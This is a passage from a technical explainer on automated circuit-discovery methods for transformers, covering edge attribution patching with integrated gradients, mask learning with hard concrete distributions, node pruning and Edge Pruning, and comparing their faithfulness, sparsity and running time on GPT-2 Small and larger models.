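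The remedy is to measure the slope at several points along the way. Divide the range from −6 to 6 into five equal parts and take the midpoint of each:

| a | −4.8 | −2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.250 | 0.076 | 0.008 |

The average slope is 0.0837, and multiplying it by 12 gives an estimated drop of about 1.00. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output.

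Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. Their path runs in a straight line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's embeddings. They run the model on m blends of the two, measure the gradient at each receiving node and average:

score(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(blend k), for k = 1 to m

Blend k is a fraction k/m of the way to the clean prompt, so the last blend is the clean prompt. With m = 1, the method is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP, though m = 3 was enough in their tests.

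The blending happens at the input, so the activations inside the model don't necessarily move in a straight line, and they all move together. The sum therefore doesn't give the exact effect of a single edge, whereas in the sigmoid example it would with enough steps. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a version that blends the activations themselves. It performed about as well but is slower because it has to process the layers one after another.

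EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which ordinary EAP cannot use. Ordinary EAP takes the gradient on the clean prompt, where the divergence between the model and itself is zero. Zero is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero, and so is every edge's score. EAP-IG takes gradients on blended inputs, where they are generally not zero.

### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on GPT-2 Small, mostly at sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges. They rescaled the task metric so that 0 is the model's score on corrupted prompts and 1 is its score on clean ones.

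| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" | Both methods level off at about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both exceed 0.8 in larger circuits |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits |
| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size |
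| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | At 2,000 edges, EAP about halfway and EAP-IG with KL divergence fully faithful |

They also scored every edge by actual patching, one at a time, to find circuits without approximation error. On IOI, these circuits quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, so errors in the gradient estimates were lowering faithfulness on that task. On Greater-Than and capital–country, actual patching had no clear advantage over EAP-IG.

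EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because, unlike the other methods, it did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. As a result, many heads in its circuits had no input. Deleting the disconnected parts of its circuits with 100 and 200 edges left nothing.

It is less clear why averaging gradients helps in general. EAP-IG's scores correlate better with real patching than EAP's do, at above 0.8 on every task, but their typical error is hardly smaller, and their ranking of all edges agrees less well with patching. The ranking is better than EAP's among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. This would fail in the sigmoid example, where the curve is flat at both ends and the estimate would stay at 0.03.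 Yet it matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement, so curves that are flat at both ends seem to be rare on these tasks, or at least rarely affect the result.

### Overlap and faithfulness can disagree

Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. Both look like successes by the standard that Conmy, Syed and their colleagues had used.

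A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still fail, because one missing edge can break the path the signal travels along. Overlap scores give that edge the same weight as any other. On subject–verb agreement with about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and edges with the circuit found by real patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was far less faithful.

The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Researchers often take shared components as evidence that a model uses one mechanism for two tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either, and then ran each circuit on the other task. The circuits for hypernymy and capital–country had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country prompts, but the capital–country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy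 prompts. No symmetric measure of overlap could predict both numbers. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, but this comes largely from pairs with very high or very low overlap, where the result is unsurprising.

In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, David Bau argues that ACDC's main contribution was the idea of testing automated methods against known circuits, and that this idea has held up reasonably well. Researchers can measure faithfulness without a reference circuit, even on a task that nobody has studied by hand, but a faithful circuit may still be incomplete.

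### Separate scores for each token position

Ordinary EAP adds up an edge's scores over all token positions, which can hide important edges. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. The sum can also favour the wrong edge, since one that scores 1.5 at two positions ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that letting scores cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts.

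Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives each component a separate node at every position. It also scores the edges along which attention carries information between positions. To score one of these edges, PEAP swaps in the corrupted key, value or query and recomputes the attention head's output exactly. It then multiplies the change in output by the gradient at the head's output, so only the effect on the rest of the model is a linear estimate.

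Prompts of different lengths need a further step, because the fifth token may be a noun in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and add up the scores within each span. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write and apply the labels. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human labels once the researchers told Claude which tokens mattered most to the model under study. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the method still doesn't work on a lot of ordinary text.

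On Greater-Than, PEAP matched the faithfulness of ordinary EAP circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. It also found smaller faithful circuits on IOI and, in Llama-3-8B, on a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns. Some of this saving comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit must include an edge at every position or at none.

### Splitting activations instead of using gradients

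Contextual decomposition does not use gradients. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits a head's output into its average over reference prompts, labeled "irrelevant", and its deviation from that average, labeled "relevant". The method then follows both parts forward through the model. A linear layer transforms each part separately and divides its constant term between them in proportion to their size. In an attention head, terms that depend only on relevant parts stay relevant, and everything else counts as irrelevant.

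A head's score is the size of the relevant part that reaches a target, divided by the size of the irrelevant part. The search starts with the model's output as the target, picks the highest-scoring heads, makes them the new targets and repeats. It then removes any unnecessary heads from the circuit.

The method had an average AUC of 97% when compared with the hand-made circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP was about as fast but had a slightly lower AUC on IOI and Greater-Than. These comparisons cover only attention heads, not MLPs or individual edges. In Hsu and colleagues' faithfulness tests, their circuits matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP's circuits needed, but hand-made circuits of the same size did better than both.

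They describe the method as free of approximation, and the two parts do always add up to the real activation. But where the model mixes them, a rule determines which part receives the mixed terms, so the relevant part may not equal the change that real patching would cause.

### Scores that depend on the other edges

A single score per edge cannot represent how the edge's importance depends on other edges, as with the two redundant inputs to Conmy and colleagues' OR gate. The table compares that gate with an AND gate, ReLU(x + y − 1). For both gates, the inputs x and y are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the clean output is 1. The table gives the drop in output and the size of each edge's score, assuming that x and y rise steadily along the path that EAP-IG follows.

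| | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from patching one edge | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from patching both edges | 1 | 1 |
| EAP score of each edge | 0 | 1 |
| EAP-IG score of each edge, with many steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |

EAP correctly estimates the effect of patching one edge in both cases, yet it discards both of the OR gate's edges. EAP-IG detects the OR gate because it changes x and y together, which may partly explain why its circuits are more faithful. But it gives the two gates identical scores, so it cannot show that only the AND gate needs both edges.

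EAP also computes its scores from gradients measured with every edge clean, whereas in a circuit that keeps 1% of the edges, the other 99% carry corrupted activations. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that scoring edges independently may be less accurate than a sequential search such as ACDC, and their procedure for building a connected circuit never updates the scores as it adds edges. Running ACDC on EAP's output accounts for earlier removals, but only when testing the edges that EAP kept. Mask learning adjusts all the edges at once, so the value of keeping one depends on the current state of the others.

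## Learning masks over weights and whole components

Mask learning assigns a variable called a mask to each weight, component or edge that could be removed. A mask of 1 keeps that part of the model and a mask of 0 removes it. Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only the masks, setting as many as possible to 0 while the masked model still does the task.

### Why a yes-or-no choice has no gradient

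Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing variables in small steps, so it cannot directly train a mask that must be either 0 or 1. Suppose a program keeps a unit whenever a number θ is above zero. Raising θ from 1.2 to 1.3 changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero, as it is everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Penalizing circuit size raises the same problem, because the natural measure of size is the L₀ norm, the number of nonzero masks, which changes only in whole steps.

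If each mask can take any value between 0 and 1 and is rounded at the end, training may settle on many masks near 0.5, and rounding those produces a model that was never tested during training. An L₁ penalty on the size of the masks pushes them towards zero, but it also shrinks the masks of units that matter. An L₀ penalty is the same for every nonzero value, so it doesn't cause this shrinkage.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, found a way to use the L₀ norm with gradient descent to compress networks during training. They made each mask random. If a mask is 1 with probability π, the expected loss varies smoothly with π, and the expected number of kept units is the sum of the probabilities. The gradient of the expected loss is hard to estimate from samples, because general-purpose estimators for binary samples are very noisy.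 The two usual remedies both replace the binary sample with a smooth function of random noise.

### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues' remedy draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

Here σ is the sigmoid and z is the mask. Each mask has its own log α, which is the only quantity that training adjusts. The temperature β controls how strongly s gathers near 0 and 1, but s never reaches either. The second line therefore stretches the range to run from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, and the third cuts off whatever falls outside 0 and 1. With log α = 2 and β = 2/3, three draws give:

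| u | s | Stretched value s̄ | Mask z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.994 | 1.093 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.427 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| 0.02 | 0.055 | −0.034 | 0 |

At these settings, about 60% of draws give a mask of exactly 1, about 3% give exactly 0, and the other 37% fall in between. Only the draws in between carry a gradient from the loss, because a slight change in log α leaves the other masks at 0 or 1. The average mask over many draws still varies smoothly with log α, which is enough for training to work.

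The probability that a mask is not zero has a simple formula, so the full objective is

average loss over prompts and draws + λ Σ σ(log αᵢ − β log(−γ/ζ))

with the sum running over all masks. In the example, the mask adds 0.973 to the sum. The coefficient λ sets the price of keeping a unit, and a higher λ gives a smaller circuit.

After training, the researcher has to remove the randomness from the mask. Louizos and colleagues do this by putting σ(log α) through the same stretch and cut-off, which gives a mask of 0.957 when log α is 2. A fractional value is good enough for compression, but each weight or component must be either in a circuit or out of it, so circuit-discovery methods also round the mask to 0 or 1.

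### The straight-through estimator

The other remedy uses the same s, which researchers also call a Gumbel-sigmoid because log u − log(1 − u) has the same distribution as the difference between two Gumbel random variables. It skips the stretching and rounds s at once:

- In the forward pass, z is 1 if s > 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- In the backward pass, the program pretends that z was s and uses the slope ∂s/∂log α = s(1 − s)/β.

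The three draws in the table then give masks of 1, 0 and 0. A mask is 1 with probability σ(log α), which is 0.88 in the example, so the sum of these probabilities can serve as the penalty.

The advantage is that every training step runs a real circuit, with each unit fully on or fully off. Hard concrete masks often leave units partly on, which does not happen in the finished circuit. But the estimator uses the gradient of a different function from the one the model computed. For u = 0.1 it gives a slope of 0.37, although a small change in log α would leave the mask at 0. Louizos and colleagues rejected the estimator because its gradients are biased. Yu and colleagues still use it in DiscoGP, which prunes weights and edges together.

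### From probing to circuit discovery

Researchers first applied hard concrete masks to language models for probing rather than circuit discovery. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to find out whether they contain some information, such as each word's part of speech. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its success reveals little about the model. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced Subnetwork Probing, which tries to avoid this problem by searching for a part of the model that already performs most of the task. The method can set the model's weights to zero but cannot otherwise change them. It trains the masks together with a simple classification layer on top of the model.

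They tested it on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and varied how many weights shared a mask, from a single weight to a whole matrix. Their main experiments used one mask per neuron. On dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words), the subnetworks scored 86.9, compared with 76.7 for a conventional probe with one hidden layer. The gains were about three points on part-of-speech tagging and on recognising names. Even with one mask for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, which left only 72 yes-or-no choices, accuracy stayed high on tagging and parsing. As a control, they fitted masks to models with randomly reset weights.

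Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training and then raised it steadily over the next half, which improved the search. The surviving weights for parsing lay in later layers than those for tagging, and those for recognising names lay later still. Researchers still use the version with one mask per weight, as in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

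For their comparison with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues changed what the masks act on. They put them on the activations of components such as heads and MLPs instead of on weights. They dropped the classification layer, since a language model already produces an answer. They replaced the loss on labelled answers with KL divergence from the full model, or with the task's own metric. And instead of scaling a component towards zero, their mask mixes its clean and corrupted activations:

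z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

A component whose mask is 0.412 thus passes on 41.2% of its clean activation and 58.8% of its corrupted one. Since λ does not determine a circuit's size in advance, they trained masks at 32 values of λ, from 0.01 to 250, to get circuits of many sizes on the induction task.

### Ranking heads without training a mask

Head importance scores avoid the training altogether. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a variable ξ_h, left it at 1 and measured how steeply the loss L changes with it:

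I_h = average over x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h| = average over x of |Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x)|

where Att_h(x) is the head's output on input x. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads on an input. Conmy and colleagues extended the score to other components and replaced Att_h(x) with the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. This makes it attribution patching for nodes, except that the absolute value comes before the averaging. A head that raises the loss on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half therefore scores high, whereas EAP's averaging would cancel the two effects.

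Michel and colleagues first removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. Translation quality changed by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, and in four of those cases it improved. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the lowest scores, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Most heads could be removed individually but not together, like the two inputs to the OR gate. The gradient-based ranking also gave better results than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one.

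*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) bounds the damage from removing several heads by the sum of their scores plus a second-order term that the scores leave out. It also notes that a head that focuses on a few tokens and one that spreads its attention widely can have similar scores if their outputs are comparable. The score measures how much the loss depends on a head and doesn't indicate what the head does.

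### What each kind of mask can show

A mask over weights can make a model very sparse without removing any edges between components. In GPT-2 Small, a head computes its query from the 768 numbers in the residual stream, using a matrix of 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights. If a mask removes 98% of these weights at random, about 983 remain, and roughly 560 of the 768 numbers still feed into the query. An edge from an earlier component disappears only if that component writes only to numbers that no longer feed into the query. In practice, every edge into the query would survive, and the same holds throughout the model. Such a mask can show that a task needs few weights, but it doesn't simplify the picture of which components communicate.

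Removing weights does not necessarily remove neurons, because a neuron stays active until the mask has cut every weight leading into it. In DiscoGP's circuit for IOI, all 3,072 hidden neurons in each of GPT-2 Small's 12 MLPs were still active.

A mask over nodes removes whole components, but it cannot drop a single connection of a component that it keeps. In the nine-edge model, a node mask can keep or remove each head and the MLP, so it can produce only eight of the 512 possible subsets of edges. Removing head 2 also removes its three edges, leaving six. If head 1 matters only through its effect on the MLP, a node mask that keeps head 1 must still keep its edge to the output. Using smaller nodes, down to single neurons, shows which parts of a component matter but not where their output goes.

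### Masking blocks, heads and neurons together

Multi-granular node pruning learns masks at several levels at once. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, put hard concrete masks on each layer's attention block and MLP block, on every head, and on the neurons inside both blocks. GPT-2 Small needs only 55,465 masks. As in Conmy and colleagues' version of Subnetwork Probing, each mask mixes a clean and a corrupted activation. The loss is

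(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ × (sparsity penalty)

L_faith is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit. L_task is max(0, m − (logit of the right answer − logit of the wrong answer)), which is zero once the right answer leads by at least m. The sparsity penalty is the expected L₀ norm, which Haider and colleagues rescale at each level so that tens of thousands of neuron masks do not outweigh the 24 block masks. After training, they keep a node if its mask is more likely than not to be above zero. If they remove a block or head, they also remove everything inside it.

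The task term can make the circuit behave differently from the full model, because it rewards a larger lead for the right answer until that lead reaches the margin, even if the full model's lead is smaller.

They trained the masks on 150 to 200 prompts per task and compared the results with Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method for learning masks over edges. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. In the last three columns, the node pruning result comes first and the Edge Pruning result second.

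| Task | Heads kept, of 144 | MLPs kept, of 12 | Hidden MLP neurons removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 6 | 73.6% | 93.7% / 94.8% | 0.466 / 0.169 | 95.8% / 95.2% |
| Pronouns | 32 | 3 | 91.1% | 94.7% / 98.9% | 0.337 / 0.070 | 98.4% / 98.8% |
| Greater-Than | 9 | 6 | 90.9% | 99.2% / 98.8% | 0.048 / 0.044 | 99.2% / 97.0% |

The node circuits are small and accurate, but Edge Pruning's circuits are more faithful on all three tasks. The node circuits' KL divergence is about three times as high as Edge Pruning's on IOI and about five times as high on pronouns. Haider and colleagues' claim that one can remove most neurons with negligible effect therefore holds for accuracy but not for the whole output distribution.

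Circuit sizes are harder to compare because each way of counting is biased against one of the methods. Haider and colleagues count a component as removed by Edge Pruning only if it is entirely disconnected, so one surviving edge keeps a whole MLP with all its neurons. By that standard, Edge Pruning removed no MLPs. Counting edges is biased against node pruning because it assumes that every pair of remaining nodes is connected.

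For Greater-Than, node pruning kept the MLPs in the first two and last four layers, which is consistent with the late MLPs in the hand-made circuit. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the Greater-Than circuit had a KL divergence of only 0.005 and kept all 25 heads in each of four layers and no heads anywhere else. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is highly localised. But the circuit also kept about 97% of the attention neurons in those four layers, so the block masks did nearly all the attention pruning, and the result gives little evidence about which of the 100 heads matter.

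The main practical advantage of node pruning is that it uses less memory. Edge Pruning has to store each component's output separately to mask each connection, but node pruning does not. On GPT-2 Small, node pruning used 6.3 gigabytes and took 350 seconds, compared with 33.4 gigabytes and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning. EAP took only 21 seconds but used 72.8 gigabytes, largely because Haider and colleagues loaded its whole dataset as a single batch.

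The savings let Haider and colleagues run node pruning on Llama-3.1-8B with one 40-gigabyte GPU. The model's IOI circuit kept 9% of the heads but 72% of the MLP blocks. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, 58 of 512 heads remained on IOI, and some of the late ones attend to the right name and promote it, as Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 Small. Haider and colleagues also identify heads as suppressing the repeated name, but they describe these heads as reducing the right name's lead over the repeated one, which would favour the repeated name.

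A node circuit does not show which of its nodes exchange information, so Haider and colleagues also tried pruning edges after pruning nodes. In a separate run on IOI, this raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1%. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%, while the KL divergence barely changed. Edge pruning needed only 1.3 gigabytes of additional memory because node pruning had already removed most of the graph.

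## Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over connections

Edge Pruning gives every connection in the model its own mask and trains all the masks together. Bhaskar and colleagues, who presented the method at NeurIPS 2024, wanted to avoid both ACDC's thousands of separate tests and EAP's rough estimates.

### Two activations on every edge

If z is the mask of an edge, the edge carries

z × current activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

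Edge Pruning mixes a corrupted and a current activation for each edge, as Conmy and colleagues did for whole components in their version of Subnetwork Probing. The corrupted activation comes from running the full model on the corrupted prompt. The current activation comes from running the masked model on the clean prompt, so it reflects any masks applied earlier in the model.

Take the one-block model with two heads and an MLP. Suppose the MLP's three incoming edges have masks of 0.9 for the embedding, 0.4 for head 1 and 0 for head 2. Writing h₁ for head 1's current output and h₁′ for its corrupted one, the MLP receives

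0.9x₀ + 0.1x₀′ + 0.4h₁ + 0.6h₁′ + h₂′

The edge from head 1 to the model's output has its own mask, which might be 1. The MLP and the output must then receive different amounts of h₁. An ordinary transformer can't do this, because every later component reads the same total.

Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep the residual stream as a list of all the outputs so far, which they call a disentangled residual stream. Each node computes its own weighted sum from the list. Edge Pruning needs so much memory because in GPT-2 Small this list grows to 157 vectors at each token position, whereas the ordinary model stores one running total, and the corrupted run needs a second list of the same length.

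### Reaching a target sparsity

Each mask follows the hard concrete distribution. The loss is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, plus a term that depends on the circuit's sparsity s and a target t:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

λ₁ and λ₂ change during training, unlike the fixed λ in Louizos and colleagues' method. The masks are updated by gradient descent on the loss, and the two coefficients by gradient ascent. If the target is 0.9 and the sparsity is only 0.8, both coefficients grow at every step, so the loss penalizes the shortfall more heavily until the circuit reaches the target. If the sparsity overshoots, t − s becomes negative and λ₁ falls. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way to turn a constraint into part of a loss.

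The target sparsity starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps, so the model loses its edges gradually. Runs usually end slightly below the target. To get very sparse circuits, Bhaskar and colleagues set the target above 1, which no circuit can reach, so training keeps favoring the removal of edges until it stops.

Training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node and multiplied it by the mask of every edge leaving that node. A head in GPT-2 Small's first layer has 409 outgoing edges, and a node mask of 0 removes them all. A node mask can't restore an edge whose own mask is 0. The paper's main description applies the sparsity term only to edge masks, but the listed settings for GPT-2 Small also include a target for node masks, such as 0.72 on IOI.

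After training, each mask has to be turned into a decision to keep or remove its edge. Bhaskar and colleagues take the average of all the masks as the share of edges to keep, then search for the cut-off that keeps that share. If the masks average 0.034, the circuit consists of the 3.4% of edges with the highest mask values. The cut-off usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher who wants a circuit of an exact size can choose a different cut-off, but training again is safer if that size is very different. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained masks at 22 targets to cover the range of circuit sizes.

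### Weighing edges against each other

Because ACDC decides on one edge at a time, it can produce a larger circuit than necessary. Suppose a component depends on a signal that can arrive either through edge C or through edges A and B together. The divergence is 0 if either route is intact and 1.2 if both are broken. If ACDC tests C first, it removes C because the divergence stays at 0. It then has to keep both A and B. A circuit with C alone would also have a divergence of 0, with one edge fewer.

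In mask learning, let a, b and c be the probabilities of keeping each edge. The expected divergence, ignoring masks between 0 and 1, is

1.2 × (1 − c) × (1 − ab)

The slope of this expression with respect to each probability is the benefit of keeping that edge slightly more often. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the slope is 1.2 × 0.19, or about 0.23, for C and 1.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.11, for A and for B. Only C's benefit exceeds the penalty of 0.15 per edge, so training raises c and lowers a and b. As a and b fall, the benefit of keeping C grows, and training ends with a circuit that contains only C.

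Training can also restore an edge whose mask has started to fall, while ACDC never reverses a removal. But gradient descent can still end at a suboptimal circuit, and training all the masks together does not make circuits complete. If two edges are redundant, the sparsity term favours dropping one of them, as ACDC does, and random draws during training help determine which one remains.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

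Earlier researchers had usually evaluated a circuit on the prompts they used to find it. Bhaskar and colleagues split each dataset into training, validation and test prompts, so that a circuit that fit only a few prompts would score badly. They ran IOI in two versions, one with a single sentence template, like the version Conmy and colleagues used, and one with 30. For the pronoun task, they generated prompts from the 1,000 most popular names for boys and for girls in 2000.

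| Task | Training prompts | Test prompts | KL divergence of Edge Pruning's circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, one template | 50 | 50 | Similar to the others', slightly lower at high sparsity |
| Pronouns | 150 | 378 | Similar to the others', slightly lower at high sparsity |
| IOI, 30 templates | 200 | 36,084 | Much lower than ACDC's and EAP's |
| Greater-Than | 150 | 12,240 | Much lower than ACDC's and EAP's |

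On IOI with 30 templates, an Edge Pruning circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as an ACDC circuit at 96.8% and had a similar logit difference. The Edge Pruning circuit kept roughly 390 edges, compared with roughly 1,040 for ACDC. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that methods that learn masks usually find sparser circuits than patching or attribution. On Greater-Than, EAP performed better than ACDC at high sparsity, and still performed respectably at 99.5%.

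Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the gap is small on the first two tasks because those tasks are simple, with one template or only two plausible answers. Testing edges one at a time, or estimating their effects from gradients, may be accurate enough for such tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran Edge Pruning and EAP themselves. EAP's divergence was about twice Edge Pruning's on pronouns and Greater-Than, although Edge Pruning's circuits had far fewer edges. On IOI, EAP's divergence was about 14 times as high, and its circuit ranked the wrong name first on every test prompt.

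The methods ranked in much the same order on other measures. Edge Pruning's circuits matched the full model's top answer more often than the other methods' circuits, with the largest gap on IOI. On Greater-Than, a circuit can get a good probability difference by always predicting 99, so Bhaskar and colleagues also compared only the ten years on either side of the start year. Edge Pruning did better on that measure too. But it was only about as good as ACDC at finding the components in the hand-made circuits, with a slightly higher AUC on IOI and a slightly lower one on Greater-Than.

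"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" also tested whether edges matter as much in the circuit as in the model. It removed each edge in four circuits, once from the full model and once from the circuit, and each time measured how far the output diverged from that of the intact full model. Edges with a large effect in the model also had a large effect in the circuit. Some edges had no effect in the model but a small one in the circuit, probably because the circuit lacks the backup routes that compensate in the full model. The test covered only edges that the circuit kept, so it cannot show whether Edge Pruning discarded important ones.

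Repeating the training with 12 random seeds gave circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but not always with the same edges.

### Running time and the number of prompts

Bhaskar and colleagues timed the three methods on IOI at 96.6% sparsity, using one Nvidia H100 GPU:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 400 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
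| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |

With 200 prompts, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC more than five hours and EAP 21 seconds. ACDC's time roughly doubled when the number of prompts doubled. At that rate, ACDC would take more than three months on 100,000 prompts.

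Edge Pruning takes about as long on a large training set as on a small one because it always runs 3,000 steps of 32 prompts, or 96,000 prompts in total. With a training set of 200, it uses each prompt about 480 times, and with 100,000 it uses most of them once. The larger set lowered the divergence only from 0.25 to 0.20, so a few hundred prompts are almost enough for this task.

With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning was also about four times faster than EAP. This matters less in practice, because EAP gained nothing from the additional prompts and nobody would need to run it on so many. Part of the difference probably also comes from the speed of the software, since EAP needs less computation per prompt than a step of Edge Pruning. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports running EAP on 200 IOI prompts in 4 seconds,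 also on an H100.

Their time for Edge Pruning, 2,921 seconds, is close to Bhaskar and colleagues' figure and supports it. Haider and colleagues list the same times as Bhaskar and colleagues to the second, so they appear to have copied the times instead of measuring again.

ACDC can be faster than Edge Pruning on other hardware. In their paper on PAHQ, a faster version of ACDC that uses mixed precision, Wang and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on an Nvidia H20, which has much less computing power than an H100. Edge Pruning took about 3.5 hours and 33 gigabytes of memory, compared with 22 minutes and 5 gigabytes for PAHQ. Ordinary ACDC took 99 minutes in the same paper's IOI timings. Edge Pruning still reached a lower KL divergence, between 0.19 and 0.27 after 3,000 steps. Its advantage in faithfulness on IOI has therefore held up in tests by several groups, but its speed advantage depends on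 the hardware, the number of prompts and ACDC's threshold.

### Two compiled programs

Edge Pruning recovered exactly the correct edges in the two compiled tracr models used to test ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues used zero ablation, as Conmy and colleagues had when ACDC achieved a perfect AUC on both models. The test therefore confirms that Edge Pruning works but does not show that it is better than ACDC.

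Bhaskar and colleagues had to tune Edge Pruning for the list-reversing program, where they found it easy to push too hard or not hard enough towards sparsity. They solved the problem by training for 6,000 steps instead of the 720 they used for the other program. Researchers can check their settings against the known circuit in a compiled model, but they can't do this with a trained language model.

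### Circuits that answer correctly when the model does not

A circuit with a low average divergence can still differ from the model on particular kinds of prompt. Zhang and colleagues looked at the IOI prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. The model picks the wrong one of the two names on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. They ran Bhaskar and colleagues' code on 13,000 prompts with three seeds and selected the smallest circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's logit difference on a rescaled measure, which had 256, 268 and 268 edges.

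The circuits made the same choice as the model on 94% to 99% of the prompts it got right, depending on the ablation, but on only 11% to 18% of those it got wrong. On the other prompts the model got wrong, the circuits gave the correct answer. Such a circuit explains how the model succeeds at the task but little about why it makes mistakes.

One reason is that only 135 of the 13,000 training prompts were errors, so they made up about 1% of the average that training minimises. To test this explanation on ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight. ACDC's circuits then reproduced 37% of the errors instead of 9%, but 91% of the model's correct answers instead of 99%. Errors also tend to be close calls, where a small change in the logits can reverse the answer. But when they compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, Edge Pruning's circuits still reproduced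 84% of the correct answers and 17% of the errors under interchange ablation.

Circuits found by other methods share this weakness. The hand-made circuit reproduced 10% to 41% of the errors, and a 402-edge ACDC circuit reproduced 8% to 25%. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 42% to 51%, but it had 6,498 edges. The missing errors seem to come from components that small circuits leave out. When Zhang and colleagues restored selected attention-head outputs to the hand-made circuit, it reproduced 75% of the errors in a new set of prompts, up from 14%, and lost almost none of its agreement on correct answers.

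### CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to the version of CodeLlama-13B trained to follow instructions. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They generated 3,840 expressions for training and 3,070 for testing. They wanted to know whether the model uses the same mechanism when it receives an instruction as when it receives three solved examples (few-shot prompting). They trained one circuit for each kind of prompt, then tested both circuits, and the edges the two circuits share, on both kinds.

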